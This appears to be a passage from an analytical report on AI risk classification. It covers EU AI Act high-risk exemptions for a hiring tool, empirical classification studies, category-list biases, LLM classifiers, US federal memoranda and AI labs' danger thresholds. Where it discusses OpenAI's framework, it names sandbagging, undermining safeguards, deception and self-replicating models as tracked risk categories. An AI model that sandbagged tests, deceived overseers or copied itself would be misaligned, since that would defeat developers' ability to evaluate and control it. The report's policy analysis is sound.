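Factual categories can still affect a decision. If an admissions office uses software to sort applications by previous school and its staff open only one folder, applicants in the other folders have no chance of admission. The software would probably remain exempt because it has neither ranked nor hidden any applications, unless its provider had designed or advertised it for screening applicants this way. An applicant would have to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination.

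Two of the Commission's recruitment examples are also close to the boundary between exempt and high-risk. A system that looks up whether a lawyer is a member of the bar is exempt, although a "not confirmed" result could have serious consequences for the applicant. A system that tests whether a pilot's eyesight meets the required threshold is high-risk. Both check a fixed requirement for the job, but the first only retrieves a fact that a bar association has recorded, and staff follow up any problem. The second takes the measurements itself, and its results directly determine who is eligible.

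**Improving finished human work.** A system meets the second condition only if it refines the result of an activity that a person has already completed. Polishing the wording of a decision or flagging contradictions in it qualifies, but proposing a substantially different decision or making any change to the rights or economic position of the people affected does not.

**Detecting patterns in past decisions.** The third condition allows a system a larger role. The system can compare a teacher's grades with the same teacher's earlier ones and flag anomalies, which can lead the school to change a grade. But it must be used only after the teacher has finished grading, and it may not derive grading criteria from the old marks and propose a new grade. Before any grade changes, someone must also review the case properly by looking at the original evidence as well as the system's output.

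The fourth condition covers preparatory tasks, such as indexing or searching, that are done before an assessment begins. A system that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines qualifies, because this information is general. It no longer qualifies if it recommends what to do about a particular claimant, because its output is then part of the assessment.

A single extra feature can change a product's classification. In another of the Commission's examples, software that writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has listed is exempt. If the software itself determines the necessary qualifications, and therefore who is qualified to apply, it becomes high-risk.

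A system that profiles people does not qualify for the exemption, whichever condition it meets. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance, reliability or likely behaviour. Merely grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may not involve any prediction or judgement.

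Profiling keeps a system high-risk even when the person profiled is not the subject of the decision. The Commission describes a system that detects departures from a company's usual hiring pattern and also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. It might meet the third condition, but it stays high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. A similar audit of past decisions is exempt if it uses anonymised data and assesses no identifiable person.

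### The hiring tool in parts and as a whole

The hiring vendor could try to use these conditions by presenting its tool as four systems. This is how the modules would probably fare under the Commission's draft:

| Module | Sold alone | Inside the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| CV reader | Exempt | High-risk: supplies the data for the scores |
| Duplicate detector | Exempt if it only marks duplicates, doubtful if it deletes them | High-risk: affects which applications the scorer receives |
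| Scorer | High-risk | High-risk |
| Scheduler | Exempt | High-risk: turns the top scores into interviews |

Sold alone, the CV reader could even sort degrees into standard categories and stay exempt, provided that it gave none of them more weight.

The exemption is less certain for the duplicate detector. In the visa example, the software only marks exact duplicates, and the Commission exempts it on the condition that it doesn't filter out or hide documents. The hiring tool, however, removes duplicates. If it also removes near matches, it could delete a corrected CV and keep the faulty one, or confuse two applicants with the same name. The vendor would be safer if the module marked suspected duplicates and let a recruiter decide what to delete.

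The scorer cannot qualify for an exemption. The Commission counts any assessment of an applicant's suitability as evaluation if it appreciably influences the hiring process, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. Scoring people on how well they are likely to do a job is also profiling.

When the scheduler is sold alone, it finds a time that suits both sides and passes on requests such as sign language interpretation, and neither task helps to select anyone.

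In the complete tool, the CV reader feeds the scorer, and the scheduler automatically books interviews with the highest scorers. Paragraph 75 of the draft treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The modules together determine who gets an interview, so the whole tool, including the scheduler, is high-risk. Under paragraph 90, a module that meets one of the four conditions loses its exemption in such a combination.

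The vendor can still separate a module, but changing its description is not enough. Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and does not feed or structure outputs that materially influence the case. If the function is also put into service independently and contributes nothing to a high-risk purpose, it is outside the high-risk category and its provider needs no exemption.

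The vendor could, for example, sell the scheduler as a separate product that books whichever applicants a recruiter names. That would probably restore the scheduler's exemption, and rightly, because it would no longer act on the scores. Separating the CV reader is harder, because as long as the scorer depends on the CV reader's data, an applicant can lose an interview when that module misses a degree. Putting the four modules under separate contracts would make no difference if data still flowed between them in the same way.

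Treating splits this way is sensible because a new description has no effect unless the product also changes. But it also applies the high-risk requirements to some calendar software that could hardly harm anyone.

The Commission applies the same approach to AI agents, even if no single action amounts to ranking. Under paragraph 75, it considers an agent's linked actions together if they jointly serve an intended high-risk purpose.

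Article 25 of the Act partly fills the gap left by the word "intended." If a general agent's provider has consistently excluded hiring, but an employer lets the agent choose whom to interview, the employer has changed the agent's intended purpose and can become subject to the provider's duties.

### When a customer connects the parts

BSA's other main objection is that suppliers could face high-risk duties because of a customer's choice. As BSA reads paragraphs 75 and 90, a company that sells a harmless scheduler could become a high-risk developer if a customer builds the scheduler into a ranking tool. BSA wants the guidelines to follow Article 25, which already determines who is responsible when a product's use changes.

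Article 25 does support BSA on who should count as the provider. A customer or other third party takes over the provider's duties if it does any of three things: puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system. The Commission mentions all three cases in paragraph 14 of its draft.

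Paragraphs 75 and 76 are compatible with this, because they set out when a combination of systems is high-risk but do not make the supplier of one part the provider of the whole. If a customer assembles the ranking tool, the Commission could classify the whole tool as high-risk and still hold the customer responsible for it.

The wording of paragraph 90 is more of a problem. It denies the exemption to the component itself if it "forms part of a complex system", but doesn't specify who must have put it there. Read literally, this means the scheduler could become high-risk on the day a customer connected it to a scorer. But the Commission also expects providers to classify their systems before putting them on the market, when a supplier cannot know what a customer will do later. BSA is therefore right to ask for a change, although its conclusion that suppliers would become liable goes beyond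 what the draft states. The Commission could solve most of the problem by limiting paragraph 90 to combinations that the component's provider makes or intends.

That limit should not protect a supplier that plans the combination. Suppose one company sells a CV reader designed to fill in the exact fields that a partner's ranking tool needs, and both companies advertise the tools together. The customer connects the two tools, but the first company plainly intended this. Its manuals and sales material would show that intent, so the ordinary test of intended purpose would cover the case.

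When the customer becomes the provider, the original provider still has duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets out what the original provider owes the new one, including technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

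A company that supplies a component for someone else's high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and help it will provide. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. Suppliers can now be fined for breaching either set of duties. So a customer's choice can create work and legal risk for the scheduler's developer even on BSA's reading of Article 25, though far less than the full high-risk requirements would.

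BSA also complains that terms such as "genuinely separable" and "material influence" are too vague to apply, and might extend to an entire business process. The scheduler is part of the selection if it books the top scorers automatically, but not if it books the people a recruiter names. It is harder to classify if the recruiter names ten people and the scheduler offers the earliest appointments to those with the highest scores. Going first may or may not help an applicant, and the draft does not make clear how much help would count as material. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify who is responsible for a combined system, but the vendor would still have to judge whether the scheduler belongs to one.

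### Dates, records and registration

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Late guidelines also contributed to the delay. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the guidelines were due on 2 February 2026 and that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause. By October, according to the European Parliament, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared.

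The new date also creates a category for systems that were already on the market. If the hiring vendor lawfully sells one unit before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Systems for other customers have no final deadline, so a vendor has a reason to describe each new version as a minor update. If the vendor retrains the scorer every month, someone will have to decide when the changes count as significant.

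According to the Commission's draft, the provider's written assessment of an exempt system must state the system's intended purpose, why Annex III covers it, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. The provider must give the assessment to an authority on request.

A provider that considers its system exempt must also register it in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this duty to save companies work. The European Parliament and Council kept it, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to list the member states where they sell the system or summarise their grounds for considering it exempt.

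The provider must still state in the entry which condition it relies on. A rejected applicant who looked up the hiring tool might therefore learn that the vendor considers its CV reader a narrow procedural task, but not why the vendor thinks it is separate from the scorer. Cutting the short summary spares providers little work, because they still have to write out their full reasoning for the authorities, and outsiders lose more, because the summary would have been the easiest place to notice a weak argument. The Commission encourages companies that buy AI systems to check the register, and a careful employer could also ask the vendor for the full assessment before signing a contract.

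## Sorting real cases: how much the answers vary with the categories

Regulators need to know how many systems will be high-risk under the EU AI Act, because that determines how many officials and auditors they have to hire. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

Two German studies found higher shares. In 2023, appliedAI, an initiative that promotes AI use in companies, rated 18% of 106 systems as high-risk (*Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*). In 2026, a related non-profit, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, rated 25.4% of 559 German AI startups as high-risk (*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*).

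| Count | Unit | Rules applied | High-risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | AI applications | Its own proposal | 5–15% (forecast) | |
| appliedAI, 2023 | 106 AI systems | Three drafts of the Act | 18% | 40% |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026 | 628 startups | The final Act, without the Article 6(3) filter | 25.4% of 559 | 69 startups, left out |

The share seems to rise with each count, but the three figures have different units and rest on different rules.

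### The 2023 count of systems

appliedAI took its 106 systems from a public library of examples that it had compiled itself, with eight to fourteen for each of ten business functions such as purchasing, marketing and human resources. It classified them under the Commission's proposal and the changes that the Parliament and the Council wanted at the time, so the four conditions for exemption in the final Act played no part.

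appliedAI rated 19 systems high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited, and could not classify the other 42. The high-risk share is therefore 18% if all unclear systems are low-risk and 58% if all are high-risk. After discussions with the European institutions, appliedAI thought most of the unclear systems could be low-risk, but it also expected companies in doubt to choose the high-risk class to be safe. Because providers classify their own systems, the share they declare high-risk may be well above the share an authority would find.

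The result also depends heavily on the mix of examples. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, compared with none of the fourteen in marketing and sales. If the library had contained twenty human resources systems, with the same proportion high-risk, the overall share would have been 24%. appliedAI chose its examples for illustration, so the 18% describes its library and is weak evidence about the market.

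Some cases were unclear because they depended on the unit of assessment. Software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance is often not part of the machine, so the assessor has to draw a boundary before asking whether the software is a "safety component". Even with a boundary, it was unclear whether software with a safety-critical job is still a safety component if a backup would prevent harm when the software fails. Seven of the ten accounting and finance systems were also unclear. One general difficulty was deciding whether a company legally required to look for money laundering or fraud is acting "on behalf of" the police.

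### The 2026 count of startups

The institute started with 628 startups and used a language model with web search to extract 2,451 use cases from their websites and product materials. Five other language models then voted on the class of each use case, and two human reviewers checked the results. Each startup received the rating of its highest-risk use case. By this rule, 142 startups were high-risk, 147 had only transparency duties and 270 were low-risk.

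The reviewers could not classify the remaining 69, mostly because the public descriptions lacked the necessary detail. If none of these startups is high-risk, the share falls to 23%, and if all of them are, it rises to 34%.

The institute concludes that the Commission's range does not apply to German AI startups. But the Commission estimated a share of applications, and a company with several applications has several chances to be high-risk. The startups had an average of 3.9 use cases each. If every use case had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, a company with four of them would have a 25% chance of at least one:

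1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.25

So a share of 7% of use cases, well within the Commission's range, could produce the institute's figure for companies. High-risk uses probably cluster in some companies, though, since a startup that sells one hiring tool may well sell another. If every use case of every high-risk startup were high-risk, the share of use cases would be about 25%, or more if those startups had more use cases than the rest. If each of those startups had only one high-risk use case, the share would be 142 out of 2,451, or 6%. The published figures are compatible with this whole range, so they cannot show that the Commission's estimate was too low.

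The share of use cases would settle much of this, but neither the main text nor the two annexes contains it. The institute could probably calculate it from existing data, because its software labelled each use case separately. The result would still cover only what German startups sell, whereas the Commission's forecast covered all AI applications.

The institute also ignored the Article 6(3) filter, because the Commission had not yet issued guidance on it. A startup that sells only an interview scheduler could therefore count as high-risk in the study but be exempt in practice. This pushes the figure up by an unknown amount, and the study's argument for delaying the high-risk duties relies partly on that figure.

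The language models rated 197 of the 559 startups (35%) high-risk. Human reviewers then moved 55 of these to a lower class and moved none in the other direction. The institute reports 89.6% accuracy for its software, but this is the share of startups for which the reviewers kept the models' class. The reviewers saw the models' labels and reasons before deciding, so they may have accepted some errors that they would not have made themselves.

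A worst-case rule also magnifies small errors in classification. The models rated 49 of the 270 low-risk startups (18%) as high-risk. As with the bank's four tests, independent false alarms on 5% of use cases would produce about that rate in companies with four use cases each. So splitting a company's products into more use cases can worsen its rating if the classifier makes errors.

The labels in the models' vote were split in a way that worked in the other direction. The institute gave the models three high-risk labels, one for AI in regulated products (Annex I), one for the sensitive uses in Annex III, and one for high-risk systems that also have transparency duties. The label with the most votes won. If three models each chose a different high-risk label and the other two chose "low-risk", the use case would be classed as low-risk, although three of the five models considered it high-risk.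 Merging the three labels before counting would reverse the result. The human reviewers could have corrected such cases, but they never raised a startup to high-risk, so either the problem was rare or they missed it.

Better descriptions would resolve some of the uncertain cases. For example, the institute suggests that shift-planning software might be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers, but could easily become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. A startup's website may well not say which data the software uses. Other cases would stay uncertain because one product can have several purposes. Predictive maintenance may be low-risk for a factory machine and high-risk for a wind turbine, and a startup can sell the same software for both.

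### What practitioners find hard

People who know their own system well can still struggle to classify it. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) tested this with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. The researchers, from the Technical University of Munich and Siemens, turned the Act's rules into an online questionnaire with definitions, examples and links to the law. They watched 11 employees use it on real projects, improved it, and then had the other 67 use it alone while the software logged their clicks.

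Participants in the first group had trouble with basic terms, including "AI system". "Safety component" was especially misleading because EU machinery law defines it differently, so an engineer who knows that definition could apply it to the AI Act and get the wrong class without noticing. Several people answered the question on prohibited practices by imagining how somebody might misuse their system, when they should have considered its intended use.

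Systems were also hard to classify if they had many functions or if the developers had not yet decided on the functions. This fits the results from the German startups, where missing details about purpose and context left many cases unresolved.

In the second group, 21 of the 67 participants agreed that they had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question on Annex I, which lists 20 EU product laws. To answer that question, a developer has to know whether any of these laws covers the product and requires an outside body to assess it. Definitions and examples were the most popular forms of help. Only six people clicked to see an expert's contact details, although many rated having an expert to contact as very helpful.

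These numbers measure how hard people found the task. Schnitzer and colleagues did not compare the answers with a correct classification, so the 46 participants who reported no difficulty may have been right or may have confidently misread a term. Because participants brought their own systems, the study also cannot show how often two people would classify the same system differently. An organisation could measure this disagreement cheaply by having several assessors separately classify the same ten product descriptions. It would need lawyers to agree on the correct answers only if it also wanted to measure accuracy.

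### How a list changes people's estimates

In many risk assessments, experts not only classify cases but also estimate how likely each kind of failure is, or decide how much weight each kind of harm should have. The list of categories can influence their answers.

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with six specific branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People then estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. The first group saw the full diagram and put about 8 failures under "other". A second group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Judging by the first group's answers, "other" should have received about 47 failures. The second group gave it 14 and spread the rest over the remaining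 branches.

Experienced mechanics did better on this task, but their estimate for "other" still rose only about half as much as it should have. So adding a box for "other harms" to an AI risk assessment will probably not make up for a missing category, because even assessors who know the field will tend to put too little in the box.

The reverse happens when someone adds categories. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities drift towards equal shares for every category on the list. They suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. A simple formula for this is

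estimate = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief

where n is the number of categories, "belief" is what the person would say without the influence of the list, and w is the strength of the pull towards equal shares.

Suppose an assessor believes that 10% of the serious failures of a hiring tool will involve discrimination, and that w is 0.3. On a list of four kinds of failure, the estimate for discrimination is 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 10%, or 14.5%. If someone splits discrimination into age, sex and ethnic origin, the list has six categories, and the three for discrimination together get 50% of an equal split. The estimate for discrimination becomes 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10%, or 22%. It has risen by about half without any new information about the tool.

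So splitting a category can change even the pooled total when the figures are expert estimates. The bank from the earlier example could avoid this problem by calculating its losses from records, but an assessor of a new kind of AI system often has no such records.

Fox and Clemen ran five studies and, according to their paper's abstract, found less bias among people who knew more about the subject. But leading experts in decision analysis, who elicit such estimates professionally, were still susceptible. A related experiment asked whether Sunday would be the hottest day of the week, using one wording that suggested two possibilities and another that suggested seven, and people's answers shifted accordingly. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication whose plan reviewers had approved in advance, mostly confirmed the effect but found it weaker, and some individual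 questions did not show it.

Weights can shift in the same way. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight criteria for the same three objectives, described with three, four, five or six criteria in total. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The effect appeared with several methods, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from overall judgments of the options.

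Some researchers dispute that this describes how individuals think. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, argued that averages over large groups tend towards even weights and do not describe any one person. A later experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that dividing a criterion can either raise or lower its weight. The objection is fair, so nobody should "correct" one assessor's weights by a standard amount. It matters less for a committee that averages its members' weights, because the committee uses the average. If averages drift towards even weights, a criterion that somebody has split in two will gain weight in the committee's result, whatever the individual members were thinking.

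The committee may be able to correct for the bias if it collects the right data. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* develops a model for estimating and removing the bias. The model assumes that people start with equal weights and adjust them too little. A simpler precaution is to ask for the same weights twice, using two different lists, and investigate any large difference.

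None of these experiments involved people assessing AI systems, so the size of the effect in AI risk assessments is unknown. The effect probably matters most for methods that rely on experts' probabilities or weights, especially where there is little past data to correct them. It should matter less for Annex III, where the assessor checks whether a use is on the list rather than dividing 100% among the categories.

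### Language models as classifiers

Companies can now have a language model do the sorting, as the appliedAI Institute did. The models it used, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are far behind current models, so the error rates it found are probably out of date.

Newer tests mostly measure whether a model knows the law. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tests models with questions about the Act, such as which articles a contractor should read before selling a modified system under its own brand. In the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), models assign scenarios to one of four risk levels. Prohibited and high-risk scenarios were easier to classify than those at the two lower levels, for which the Act's articles give less guidance. Each scenario states the system's role, domain, input data and intended use, which a real assessor often has to establish first. Tests with one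 fixed set of levels also cannot show whether a model would answer differently if the levels changed.

Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, did vary the categories, though with questions about images. They tested small models that answer multiple-choice questions by giving each option a probability. They asked one model where a guitar was in relation to a dog, and it gave the correct answer, "upper left", a probability of 98%. When they merged "upper left" and "bottom right" into a single option, the model gave that option 31% and chose "center" instead. Because the merged option includes "upper left", its probability should have been at least 98%.

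This case was extreme, but the pattern was general. Across 3,427 merged options, the smallest model gave a merged option an average of 11.5 percentage points less than it gave the separate options combined. The largest of the five models in the same family, with about 30 times as many parameters, fell short by 5.4 points. The gap was about the same whether or not the model had answered the original question correctly. Training the smallest model on correct answers raised its accuracy from 60.8% to 66.6% but left the gap slightly wider, at 12.3 points.

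A gap of this size could decide a classification. Suppose a compliance tool sends a product to a lawyer if a model considers it more than 50% likely to be high-risk. The model gives 30% each to "high-risk under Annex I" and "high-risk under Annex III" when they are separate options, so the product goes to the lawyer. If the designer merges the two options and the smallest model's average gap applies, the merged option gets 48.5% instead of a combined 60%, and the product is not sent to the lawyer.

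Training can reduce the problem. Noh and colleagues trained the models on many regroupings of the same question, with targets that added up correctly. For the smallest model, this cut the average discrepancy between regrouped and original answers from 14.8 to 5.8 points, without reducing accuracy. A user who cannot retrain a model can ask for the probability of each of the finest categories and add them up, as long as they know which ones belong to each merged category.

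Language models do not simply copy human biases, however. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities, and Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, on 160 texts that each had exactly one of three possible labels. Asked about each label separately, Jev gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average, where 1 is the only consistent total. People's probabilities also tend to add up to more than 1, but Qwen's did not. People also tend to judge an event more likely when its parts are spelled out, but neither model did.

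Qwen had a different weakness. In 196 of 480 pairs of questions, it answered "no" both when asked whether a label applied and when asked whether it did not apply. Those answers came from the probability of the model's first word. When Qwen wrote out its probabilities instead, its average inconsistency dropped from 0.293 to 0.122, compared with 0.064 for Jev. So the way a tool extracts an answer can matter as much as the choice of model.

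Jev's answers also differed by 0.09 on average between the questions "Is it this label?" and "Which label is it?" A checklist that goes through the high-risk categories one at a time could therefore give a different result from a menu of the same categories. Li and colleagues mention another comparison in which GPT-5 was almost perfectly consistent about statements and their opposites, so stronger models may have less of this problem. None of these results comes from classifying AI systems by risk. Before relying on a model for that, a company should run the same product descriptions through several versions of its own list and count how many verdicts change.

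### One federal category in place of two

In 2024, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-24-10 created two risk categories for AI used by US federal agencies, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". Its 2025 replacement, M-25-21, merged them into one, "high-impact". Agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses and mark those that fall into these categories.

The merger alone should not change how many uses an agency marks. Suppose an agency has ten uses that affect only rights, six that affect only safety and four that affect both. The old categories contain 14 and 10 uses, which add up to 24 because the four that affect both are counted twice. The agency has 20 different uses both before and after the merger, so the apparent fall from 24 to 20 comes only from ending the double counting.

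The new memorandum also changed the definition, however. In 2024, significant effects on the climate or the environment could make a use safety-impacting, but the 2025 definition omits them. A system that controls releases from a treatment plant might therefore fall outside the new definition, unless it also affects human health or critical infrastructure.

The duties changed as well. In 2024, rights-impacting uses had requirements beyond the common ones, including checks for discrimination and, where practicable, a way for people to opt out in favour of a human decision. The 2025 memorandum sets the same duties for all high-impact uses and omits the opt-out. This matters more than the new name to someone whose benefits claim an agency processes with AI. The government could have merged the categories and still applied the extra duties to every use that affects rights, so dropping them was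 a separate decision.

Comparing the totals in the 2024 and 2025 inventories cannot isolate the effect of the merger, because agencies also started and retired systems between the two and had to interpret a new definition. Under both memoranda, officials can decide that a use on the list of presumed cases does not belong in the category, so a total can change even if the systems do not. It would be better to follow individual uses that appear in both inventories. If a use was marked in 2024 but not in 2025, a reviewer can ask the agency whether the system changed, the new definition excludes the use, or an official judged it differently.

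## Setting and revising danger thresholds at AI laboratories

The companies that build the most advanced AI models write their own risk categories, while federal agencies have to work with categories that another office wrote. The companies choose which dangers to list and how much ability counts as dangerous, test their own models, and can revise the list between models. Laws in California, New York and the EU have begun to require such frameworks, but OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs before these laws and still decide most of what goes into them.

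### From a test result to a duty

These frameworks started as promises that if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes the first goal as making developers work urgently on safeguards. A company that has publicly called ability X unsafe without safeguard Y has a strong reason to build Y in time.

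OpenAI decides which safeguards a model needs in four steps. It names a category of dangerous ability, sets capability thresholds within it, evaluates each model against them, and applies the safeguards required at any threshold the model has reached. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds in each category, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no precedent.

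The duties at High differ between categories:

| Category | What OpenAI must have in place at High |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before release |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls |

At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development in any of the three categories until it has specified good enough safeguards.

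So the category can matter as much as the level. A model that reaches High only in AI self-improvement needs protection against theft, but this row of the table requires no safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. This is odd because a model that speeds up AI research will be working on its own successors. OpenAI does list a misalignment report for every High model as a potential response to "long-range autonomy", an ability it is still studying. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a mixed review of the second version, finds its structure more sensible than that of the first. It also objects that the framework commits OpenAI to little, because OpenAI never states how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

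The evaluation step causes the most trouble in practice. Anthropic (2026) admitted, when announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Despite this uncertainty, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

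The people who decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold work for the company that developed it. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders makes recommendations, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. The staffing of this work is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

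### GPT-4o without its persuasion score

The first version of the framework, which OpenAI (2023) adopted in December 2023, had four categories, each with four levels from Low to Critical. A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category. In August 2024, OpenAI published these ratings for GPT-4o, its main model at the time:

| Category | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Low |
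| Persuasion | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low |
| **Overall** | **Medium** |
| **Overall without persuasion** | **Low** |

Without the persuasion category, GPT-4o's published overall rating would have been Low instead of Medium, but OpenAI would have made the same release decision. Its rules let it release any model that rated Medium or below after safeguards, and the special security measures started at High, so Low and Medium had the same practical consequences.

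The persuasion category would have mattered if a later model had rated High on persuasion, even after safeguards, and Medium on everything else. OpenAI could not release such a model under the 2023 rules, but could if persuasion were not a category. If the model rated Critical on persuasion, the 2023 rules would have barred OpenAI even from developing it further.

### What OpenAI moved in 2025

OpenAI published the second version in April 2025. A crosswalk, which is a table that shows where each old category went, makes the changes easier to follow:

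| 2023 category | Place in the 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| Chemical and biological threats | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Research list |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |
| Model autonomy: AI research | Tracked, as AI self-improvement |
| Model autonomy: acting alone, copying itself | Research list, as two categories |
| No equivalent | Research list: sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) and undermining safeguards |

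OpenAI's tracked categories have thresholds and fixed duties. For research categories, OpenAI commits to studying the threat, developing ways to measure it and sharing summaries where feasible. Research categories have no High or Critical level, so no test result in those areas directly stops a release.

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. These are sensible tests for deciding where to spend effort, but OpenAI itself decides whether a danger meets them, and a danger that is hard to measure, or one that is slow and can be remedied, fails them however large it is.

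The crosswalk doesn't show that the 2023 persuasion category also covered deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access). Both reappear on the research list, deception under "undermining safeguards" and social engineering under "long-range autonomy". Only the ability to change people's beliefs was removed from the framework.

OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the two remaining levels correspond to specific commitments. This is true, since no commitment had depended on the line between Low and Medium, but that line did give outsiders an early sign that a model was getting more capable. Even if persuasion had stayed on the list, a model like GPT-4o would now be classed only as below High.

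The wording of individual thresholds changed too, and this is easier to miss than the removal of a category. Here is how four imaginary models would fare, assuming that each has only the ability listed:

| The model can... | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| help an expert create a new but weak biological threat | High | Below High |
| survive and copy itself on the internet with minimal instruction | Critical | No level (research list) |
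| persuade as well as a "country-wide change agent" | High | Not covered |
| find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, but not in all software | High | Critical |

The first three changes loosen the framework. The first is hard to justify under the five criteria, because OpenAI included weak new threats in 2023 as an early sign of catastrophic ones. The last change tightens the framework, and it became important in 2026. None of these changes are visible in the list of categories, which includes "cybersecurity" in both versions.

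### Whether persuasion belonged on the list

OpenAI said it removed persuasion because the framework covers only a specific definition of severe harm, and persuasion does not meet the criteria. The company said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

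The blogger thezvi disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but argued that OpenAI still has to do its part. He pointed to the old Critical level, which described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In 2023, OpenAI had called such a model "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". If that is right, persuasion can cause severe harm at a high enough level, and the argument should be about how far models are from that level.

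Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. GPT-4o had only just reached the 2023 Medium level, defined as being about as persuasive as typical human writing or a conversation with an ordinary person. Systems that outperform champions and professionals are clearly above that level.

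It is harder to say whether they are High. OpenAI defined High by comparison with a "country-wide change agent", and a debate champion is not one. Such an agent reaches millions of people, often over years, whereas these experiments measured the effect on their participants. But a chatbot can talk to millions of people at once, so a modest advantage in each conversation might add up to influence on that scale.

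*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested one way the effects of AI persuasion might accumulate. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. This weakens the fear that everyday assistants could covertly shift a population's politics, at least over two months and on one policy. It also shows that open persuasion can be strong when people agree to listen.

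The studies suggest that persuasion is measurable, which is one of OpenAI's five criteria. It probably also meets a second, being net new, because nobody in 2021 could buy expert persuasion for the price of running a chatbot. The case is weaker for severity and immediacy. Several more steps would have to follow a 21-point shift on an economic policy before it led to thousands of deaths, and voters can change their minds again.

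OpenAI had a defensible case for taking persuasion off the tracked list, but a much weaker one for leaving it off the research list. The research list is for abilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking, and OpenAI put nuclear threats there in the same revision. Adding persuasion would have been a small burden on OpenAI and would have obliged it to keep developing a threat model while the evidence came in.

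### Manipulation on other lists

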